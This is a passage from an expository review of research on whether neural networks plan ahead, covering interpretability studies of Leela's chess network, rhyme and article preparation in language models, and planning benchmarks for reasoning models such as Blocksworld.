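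Jenner and colleagues also found heads that link squares in the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece making that move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but, if they were right, not what the piece would do next. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Of all their results, this comes closest to showing that the network evaluates a future move by its consequences.

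The final test used a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe was given the square where the first move lands, and it compared the activations there with those on every other square. It was right 92 per cent of the time at its best layer, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The low score on the untrained copy shows that the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself, but the usual limits of a readout test still apply.

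In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said he would be worried about any claim about the mechanism based only on the probe. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often damaged the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size. His team also had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move, whereas Bush and colleagues could make their Sokoban network take another route. The evidence for look-ahead in chess therefore comes mostly from the patching and the attention links.

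The effects also varied between puzzles. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands on a different square, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing L12H12's link from the third move to the first mattered less than removing all its other entries. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that it can often find the right move by rules of thumb anyway.

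### One line or several

A player looks ahead by representing what could happen after a move and using that information to choose. Search, in the sense that matters for deliberation, also involves comparing several possibilities. A player who thinks only of the knight moving to g6, the pawn capturing it and the rook moving to h4 has looked ahead along one line without searching. The player would be searching if they also considered moving the rook first, worked out Black's reply and rejected the idea.

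Jenner and colleagues claimed only the former for Leela's network. They said they had not tested whether it compares different lines, and that they didn't know the algorithm. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a way to prepare it, or it might take each possible first move and assess what would follow. (A critical reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues against learned search, which is a stronger claim than learned look-ahead.)

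Jenner described a trial in which his team set up positions where either of two first moves would lead to checkmate. When they interfered with one of the moves, the network's value output still indicated a win. When they interfered with both, that output fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that judged a position by its best available line would behave this way. But they tried this on only a few puzzles and never turned it into a proper experiment.

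Cruz (2025) studied the same network more systematically in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. To test whether two lines could compete, he looked for puzzles in which the network gave at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves and was confident about what would follow each. The player's four moves had to land on different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these and his other conditions.

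The two lines begin with moves A and B. Patching the square where B lands made the network more likely to play A, as expected, because B's score comes from that square. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's line also often made A more likely, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often made B more likely. L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to that line's first move.

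This is some evidence that the network evaluates two lines and compares the results, as the search in the prize game did. However, the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. The experiment therefore supports the claim that each move's score depends on its own continuation, but it doesn't show any comparison beyond the one built into the output. Cruz also selected positions in which the network gave two moves similar probabilities. In an ordinary position, it might not represent a second line.

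### Longer lines and familiar patterns

Cruz also tested moves further ahead. In five-move puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move usually had a noticeable effect on the network's choice of first move. In seven-move puzzles, patching the landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on an untrained network, so the seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's lookahead. His probes could also predict the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect.

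The effect of a future move depended on the moves just before it. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. It was weaker when the three moves landed on three different squares, and weakest when the player's later move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The same order held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. Head L12H12 also carried information from later moves to the first and was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in lines that didn't.

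The mechanism works at several distances, whatever the particular squares, so it is more general than a list of memorised tricks, but it also depends on familiar kinds of exchange. A strong player may know that a sacrifice beside the king often works when a rook can reach the open column, and can recognise the opportunity without working through the moves. A network that had learned such a pattern would also need to link the sacrifice to the rook's future square, so patching that square or cutting the link would damage its choice. Cruz accepts that his tests cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

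By the definition of deliberation used for the Sokoban network, there is good evidence of formation in the chess network and weaker evidence of evaluation. The network represents particular future moves, and blocking information about what the moved piece could do next affects which move the network chooses. But nobody has traced how it rejects a line that fails, which researchers did in Sokoban by changing the activation at a wall. Influence turned out to be more complicated than these studies suggested.

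### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined some that it got wrong, using a technique called the logit lens to read a move from every layer.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, and the policy output normally turns the total from the last layer into a probability for every legal move. To get these probabilities after, say, ten layers, Sandmann and colleagues set the later layers' additions to zero and pass the unfinished total to the policy output. Leela's network also rescales the total after each addition, and the researchers keep the later rescaling steps so that the policy output receives numbers in roughly their usual form.

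An unfinished total might produce nonsense, so the researchers had the versions play each other. Tournament ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1082 after eleven layers, 1670 after fourteen and 2268 after all fifteen. The versions' move choices also made sense. In one puzzle, the early versions ranked captures highest, a later one ranked a check highest, and a still later one chose a rook move. All these moves lose, and only the full network chose the knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate.

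This sequence could come from a search that proposes moves and rejects them one by one, or from each layer simply taking more features of the board into account. The readings don't show that a capture stopped being the preferred move because the network had found a good reply to it.

### Solutions that disappear

In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first after one of the middle or late layers, but the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give a probability above 50 per cent to each of the player's remaining moves after the correct first move. The network could therefore find the rest of the solution from that point.

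Some of the failures are on puzzles that look simple. In 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves. The researchers also applied the value output to the positions after the correct move and after the move the network chose. In 97 per cent of cases, it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move.

An unfinished version might sometimes pick the right move by luck, since there are so many layers to read from. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again showed that the landing square of the third move was unusually important. Removing L12H12's link from that square to the first move's lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with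 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

In one example, the full network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8 per cent. Removing the single link reduced this to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead mechanism was raising the probability of the winning move, but the network still gave a higher probability to a different move.

The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move had a lower probability to begin with and so could fall less. They also don't show that look-ahead found the solution in every case. Sandmann and colleagues examined forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the link displaced that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, other links or rules of thumb could have kept it there.

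Jenner and colleagues measured how their interventions changed the log odds of the correct move. These changes can be large even when the network has no chance of choosing that move. A researcher could therefore find a look-ahead mechanism, show that removing it changes the output, and still predict the wrong move by assuming that the network will play the one the mechanism supports. So the influence condition has a weak form, in which a plan changes the probabilities, and a strong form, in which it determines the action. For the same reason, a bad move is poor evidence that a network hasn't looked ahead.

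### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten solutions, the player has to give up material, and most begin with a check, a capture or both. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To measure this, they used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as the safety of a player's king. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a feature on average:

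Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) [*c*(after move *m*) − *c*(before)],

where *π*(*m*) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move *m*, and *c* is the feature's score. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king's safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 60 and 40 per cent has an average of −8, while one that gives them 20 and 80 per cent has an average of +4. In the real network, the early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent, and the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

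To test whether the shift caused the failures that occurred at the same stage, the researchers found the direction in the activations that most increased the network's final preference for each feature, averaged over positions from ordinary play. They then steered the network by adding or subtracting that direction. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats just before the last layer worked best. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200. On Ruoss and colleagues' 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

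This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that look-ahead takes over once that preference is gone. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so a network that plays more boldly could solve more of them even without look-ahead. The steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements the preference, and Stockfish's formulas may not match the features the network uses. They found forgotten puzzles in several of Leela's networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

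The network's preference for safe moves seems to be a generalisation from more ordinary games. To check whether the searches it learned from also preferred safe moves, the researchers ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. The network would therefore have learned to play the solutions if these positions had appeared in training, but they probably never did.

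The last layer raises the network's tournament rating by about 600 points, so removing it would not be a good fix. With its full search, Leela can recover the forgotten solutions if it examines enough positions, but it needs to examine more than it would with the previous layer's policy. In puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer reduces the amount of search needed.

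## Language models that prepare a word in advance

Leela's network picks a move in one pass and starts afresh on the next board. A language model also makes one choice per pass, but its choices have to form a coherent text. Each pass assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model could plan ahead even though each pass outputs only the next token, because each pass also produces activations at every layer, and later passes can read them through attention. The model could therefore hold information about a word it will write ten tokens later, and nobody reading the text would see it. It could also choose each word only when it reaches it, and fluent writing is compatible with either process.

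Rhyme makes it easier to tell planning from improvisation. In an example from Anthropic, the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model that improvised would write as far as "starving" and then look for a word that did both, while one that planned would choose "rabbit" first and write a line that led to it.

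### The carrot couplet

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined this couplet in 2025, expecting to find improvisation. They needed units they could interpret, because a single activation in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. They therefore trained an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what part of the model computes, using a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero for any given text. Each number is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is highest and the tokens it makes more likely.

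At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" were active. These activated features for two words that would complete the rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the original line's comparison to a starving rabbit. The researchers also traced the word "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had helped produce it by activating features that come before comparisons.

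Researchers also inserted features for "green", taken from another poem, and the model then wrote lines that ended in "green" even where the word didn't rhyme. In the carrot couplet, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. This measures how readily the model writes towards a word it is given, not how often it prepares one itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always prepare the rhyme or because the transcoder has no feature for some of the words.

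*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't reproduce this experiment because the model is proprietary. Later researchers have used models whose weights anyone can download.

### From "accountant" back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on the couplet. Suppose a model has read *n* tokens and contains a representation of some word *t*. Their definition requires this representation to cause the model to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1 (forward planning), and also to write words that make *t* fit (backward planning).

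The second condition excludes many cases. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and without that representation it might never write "Austin". But the next word is "is", which anyone could predict without knowing the capital. The representation would then cause the model to write "Austin" without shaping the words before it.

To choose between "a" and "an", a language model needs some information about the noun that follows. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" can be continued with "an accountant", and the model has to write "an" before the noun. In Qwen-3 14B (a model with 14 billion weights), Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These features activated others that promote "an", and the model wrote "an".

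The test used five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and 458 descriptions of this kind. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105, so a model that always wrote "a" would get 77 per cent right without preparing anything. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes wrote "an" when it was needed, and the 14B model did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

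The small models made errors even when they could work out the answer. In a second task, the model had to complete a sentence about animals leaving a group, such as four of five dogs. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

To check that the noun features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the models got right, which made "an" less likely. In cases the models got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

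When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as the ones for "say an", rather than come from a resemblance between "accountant" and "an" in the model's output layer. The same mechanism appears with "is 1 dog", which they argue the model is unlikely to treat as a single long word, even if it could treat "an accountant" that way.

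The ability was inconsistent even in the largest of the five models. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it, and the researchers found few features for the upcoming noun. They suggest that models learn to prepare words case by case, where doing so most reduces their training errors.

### Couplets without much planning

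The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60 per cent with an exact rhyme. It made little use of the rhyme while writing most of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound then appeared in the second line and stayed active until the model wrote a matching word.

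Strengthening the features for an approaching line ending made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words early. Weakening them cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20 per cent on couplets they had previously rhymed every time. This behaviour is closer to looking up a rhyme when it is needed than to choosing a word in advance and writing towards it.

Next, the researchers replaced the sound at the end of the first line with one from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which satisfies the first condition. The middle of the second line also changed, but this did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and let the model supply it again, with the new sound still in place, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the altered ones.

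The researchers found a few signs of preparation over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the". When the researchers boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, the 14B model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about one output in ten was coherent, contained the target word and adapted the words before it.

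Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found nothing in the model that met their criteria for planning. Features for the rhyme sound and features for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select "habit" only when the model reached that word. Models can therefore produce this kind of couplet with or without planning the rhyme.

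### Where the rhyme takes effect

Maar and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families and averaged the activations at the end of the lines in each family. They then multiplied the difference between two averages by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations at a single token. If the first line ended in "brick", adding the scaled difference between "-ain" and "-ick" should make the second line end in a word like "rain".

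Making the change at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In all but the models weakest at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural one. The change had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line of each couplet, deleted its last word and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. With no first line to rhyme with, the model should return to "trick" after "And stood for years, enduring every" only if the words of that line point there. All 23 models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme family pointed to that family about as well. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at a billion weights.

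Hanna and Ameisen found hardly any backward planning in couplets, unlike Maar and colleagues, though both groups tested Qwen-3 models. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and its strong cue to the rhyme could hide a weak influence from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed that line, so even a weak influence would be detectable. But the influence might also come from subject matter. Lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" tend to be about darkness and the sky, and an average over them could capture the theme as well as the sound. A second line about stars would then suggest "night" again even if the model had not planned it.

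The two groups also differ over the articles "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between them in all 23 models by steering at the question mark towards a different answer. They highlight the shift from "an" to "a", which is easier to cause than the reverse because "a" is the default. This shift is compatible with small models seldom producing "an" on their own.

Ma and Rui sharpened the question of location by activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one token from one run into the other. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

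| Largest model in each family | Patched at last word | Patched at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B used the line break to plan its rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. At about layer 30, the influence moved to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. Patching a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, and routing the new rhyme through those five heads alone changed it in 57 per cent. These figures come from only five pairs of lines with twenty samples each, but a separate steering experiment showed the same pattern.

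If intervening on the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, that is weak evidence that the model prepared the rhyme in advance. Overwriting "fright" with "fear" makes the model behave as if the line had ended in "fear", but any system that rhymes has to use the word it is rhyming with, even if it doesn't choose the rhyme until the final moment. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence because the line break contains nothing to rhyme with, so the model must have moved the information there. That information may still be a sound to match rather than a chosen word.

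In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" here means committing to an answer early and never correcting it. In one test, Jacopin gave Gemma three lines of a verse and most of the fourth, "And found a hidden passage", then suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million unless the intervention was at the last token, which raised it to 46 per cent.

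The first version, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of the result in Claude. A correction in July withdrew part of the claim. The injection worked at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and later experiments showed that injecting at the line break had no effect in these models. The best result with a larger set of features came from an injection in the last of Gemma's 26 layers. Raising a word's probability just before the model writes it doesn't show that the model had prepared it.

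Jacopin also reports that six other methods failed to redirect the rhyme. One of them, steering with average differences, worked for Maar and colleagues. The results probably differ because Jacopin applied the average differences at the end of the prompt, when the line was almost finished, while Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the first line.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Where the rhyme responded |
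|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features | Line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features | End of first line, mainly in 8B and 14B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhymes | Last word of first line in all, line break in two Gemma sizes |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | All activations at a token | Last word of first line in most, line break in Gemma 3 27B |
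| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Word features | Last token before the rhyme |

The studies agree that Gemma 3 27B shows an effect at the line break, but none found one in a model with fewer than 9 billion weights. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B doesn't use the line break.

### Readable but unused

Ma and Rui's probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but patching there had almost no effect. These models seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line rather than from the copy at the line break.

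Text can also be predictable without any preparation. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could forecast its output many steps ahead, though the model needs only to add two each time. (In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes did no better eight tokens ahead than a guess based on how common each token is, so models don't carry a forecast of everything.)

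A story experiment shows more directly that being able to predict a word from a model's activations does not mean the model uses those activations to choose it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second one that introduced a new animal. Probes at the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals was coming, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice were stored there, the other prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases the original animal stayed.

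Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that copies of the choice at other tokens could have survived the patch. But the text gives little sign of preparation either. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals. The probe may have detected the setting, which the model could have used to choose a suitable animal when it reached the noun.

### Computed early because it is useful now

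Even when a model uses information from earlier tokens to predict a later one, it may not have computed that information for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this explanation the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The features that best predict the next token may also happen to help with later tokens. The alternative, pre-caching, is that the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token, because it will help with later ones.

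Training can reward pre-caching. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error at position *j*, and *θᵢ* the weights as used at position *i*. A transformer uses the same weights everywhere, so the gradient of the total error is the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂*θᵢ* over all positions *i* and all *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation at one position to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the *j* > *i* terms and compared them with ordinary models.

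They first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number *xₙ* and a switch. With the switch off, the right answer is *xₙ* itself. With it on, the answer is

sin(10*xₙ*₋₁) + sin(10*xₙ*₋₂) + … + sin(10*xₙ*₋₁₀).

A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily add them up if each earlier position has already computed its own sine, even though doing so doesn't help that earlier position. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes detected the sine of the current number in the ordinary model after its first layer, so a transformer can learn to store a value solely for use at later positions.

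In ordinary language, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2, and this supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

By this standard, the "accountant" feature looks like a breadcrumb. It helps the model choose the next token, "an", so a myopic model could learn it too. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition requires a representation to affect the words before its target, whereas Wu and colleagues count only what is irrelevant to the present prediction as pre-caching. The same mechanism can therefore be latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition without being evidence of pre-caching.

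### Is it planning?

Preparing a word meets the influence condition when changing the word's representation changes the text as expected. The carrot couplet and the articles both give good evidence of this. The evidence for formation is weaker than in Sokoban, because nobody has found the words leading up to the end of a line represented in advance, only the final word. The model seems to work out each of the earlier words as it comes, using the final word as one of its inputs.

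The best evidence of rival candidates is that "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and the model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". That resembles the two equal routes in the Sokoban network. But nobody has shown that the model predicted how each line would turn out and preferred one. It could favour "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot. A system with stored associations between sounds, topics and words would also activate both words, favour the stronger and fall back on the other. In most of the open models, the researchers found only a sound to match, which constrains the choice but is not itself a candidate.

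In Sokoban, researchers showed that a wall further along a route caused the network to drop that route. An equivalent test for language models would be to make one rhyme unusable for a reason that emerges only later in the line, such as a syllable limit that leaves no room for it, and check whether the features for that rhyme fade before the model starts writing. Without such a result, "preparing a word" describes the evidence better than "planning", if planning means comparing courses of action.

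### No board and no complete list

Such an experiment would be harder than in Sokoban, where every plan has a place on the board and researchers knew to look for a direction on each square. Text has no such layout, so the model might store a prepared word at the last word of a line, at the line break or at several tokens, and in any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers with about 16,000 features each give roughly 42 million combinations of feature and position for a text of 100 tokens. Nainani and colleagues print a tenth of that figure, apparently by mistake. They narrowed the search by keeping only features that affect the next token, which excludes anything the model stores purely for later.

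Researchers also have no complete list of the candidate words a model might represent. A probe can cover all four directions a Sokoban box can move, but for words, researchers depend on the features their transcoder learned. Jacopin searched about 426,000 features of Gemma 2 2B and found 287 whose top token was a clean English word. A set of 2.5 million features included many more rhyme words, but none specific to cooking or to types of computer code. A search may therefore miss a rival candidate because the transcoder has no feature for it.

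The explanations also cover very little. To trace a chain such as "accountant", "say an", "an", Hanna and Ameisen replace part of each layer with its transcoder, add a correction for the transcoder's errors on that text, and freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on it. Researchers can then calculate the effect of one feature on another exactly, using simple sums, but the replacement matches the model only on that one input. Freezing attention also hides any feature that works by changing where the model attends, as the features for an approaching line ending do. The researchers had to use separate interventions to establish how those features work.

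The parts of a model involved may differ from prompt to prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin found that each of four prompts relied most on a different attention head. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 short programming tasks and found that Gemma 2 2B prepared some tokens and improvised others, sometimes within the same program. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from zero. A feature for that later "1" led the model to write a comma and add a sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1".

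Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, and they trace a "2" in the formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions had the usual form, "find the *n*-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read which number to compute at that word. Suppressing the feature changed the program, so the feature passes their test, but it can hardly have represented a plan for that formula.

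## Language models that write out their reasoning

A language model that prepares a rhyme has to hold it in its activations, where researchers struggle to find it. But a model can also work on a problem by writing intermediate steps, which later passes can read and continue from. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, or a trace. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long traces before they answer.

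A single pass has a fixed number of layers, but a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so each pass has to do only a small part of a search carried out across the text. Some passes write down an option, others work out where it leads, and others write that it fails. The model can then return to an earlier position, because the text still contains it. The whole process could compare several courses of action even if no single pass did.

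### A four-block problem

In the puzzle Blocksworld, the player rearranges towers of blocks. Only a block with nothing on top can move, and each move takes two actions, lifting the block and putting it down. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, use a small example in their prompts. If we label the blocks with letters, A starts on D, D starts on B, and C stands alone. The goal is to have B on A and D on C.

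An invented trace for this problem might read:

1. D has to go on C, but A is on top of D.
2. Try moving A onto C. That frees D but covers C, so A has to move again. Total: eight actions.
3. Go back to the start and put A on the table instead.
4. Now D can go on C, which frees B.
5. B can go on A. Total: six actions.
6. Check: B is on A and D is on C.

Six actions is the minimum, because A, D and B all have to move. Line 2 contains a candidate, its predicted consequence and a reason to reject it, and line 3 returns to an earlier state. If line 2 led the model to line 3, this is deliberation in the full sense. But a model that already had the six-action plan could write the same lines, adding a failed attempt because the traces it learned from usually contain one.

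Real traces may contain less comparison than this. Bohnet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a problem with 50 blocks in six towers, in which one buried block had to go on top of another. In the published summary of its trace, the model lists the seven blocks above one and the three above the other, clears both and checks the resulting plan. The summary mentions no rejected alternatives, but the full trace, which Google does not release, may have contained some.

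On problems it solved, the model used about 47 tokens for every action in the shortest possible plan, or roughly 1,030 tokens for the 22 actions needed here. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the moves one after another and uses the trace as working memory for a search. The steady rate is good evidence of step-by-step work but weaker evidence of search, because a fixed recipe (clear the block, then stack it) would also use a constant number of tokens per action. A search that tried and dropped many options would probably need more tokens per action as the number of options grew. Bohnet and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a repeated pattern.

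They also put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the simple recipe no longer gave the shortest plan. The model solved about as many problems as before, 58 per cent, but its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. (They write that its successful plans in the simpler version were always optimal. However, they also report that it solved 58 per cent of those problems and only 21 per cent optimally, so many of its plans must have been too long.)

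### The same puzzle in disguise

A model may have read many block-stacking problems along with their solutions. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version of these problems, called Mystery Blocksworld, that makes this reading less useful. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) prints its rules. "Attack" replaces "pick up", and a model may attack an object only if the facts "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold. These mean that the block has nothing on it, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. After the attack, "pain" holds, meaning the hand is holding the block.

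Any plan for the ordinary puzzle translates directly into a plan for the disguised one, so the two are equally hard for a conventional planning program. A model that relies on associations between words such as "stack" and "table" can no longer use them, but it can still recognise the structure of the puzzle or apply a general procedure learned elsewhere. The disguise can also cause failures unrelated to planning. A safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's response to one disguised problem, presumably because of words like "attack".

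Early models did badly even on undisguised problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports poor results for GPT-3 and BLOOM on problems with at most five blocks, and GPT-4 failed most of the PlanBench tests. The first large improvement came with o1-preview. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8 per cent of 600 ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones and 37.3 per cent when random strings replaced the words. Earlier models had solved a few per cent of the disguised problems and none with random strings. The 60-point drop between ordinary problems and those with random strings suggests that o1-preview still depended heavily on familiar wording.

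Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder tests and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks, and allowed no tools. To disguise a task, they replaced every name in it with a random string.

| System | Plain tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
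|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's traces show that it often recognised four of the disguised puzzles, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because it solved seven fewer tasks with the disguise in both groups (97 instead of 104 among the puzzles it recognised, and 134 instead of 141 among the others).

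These results make it very unlikely that the best models are only recalling solved examples. They are less informative about whether the models compare plans. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table, then built the goal arrangement from scratch. This method always works and requires no choice between plans. In Sokoban, where a bad push can make the level unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 plain tasks and the best conventional planner solved 22.

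### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually, and used simulators to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles were Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers.

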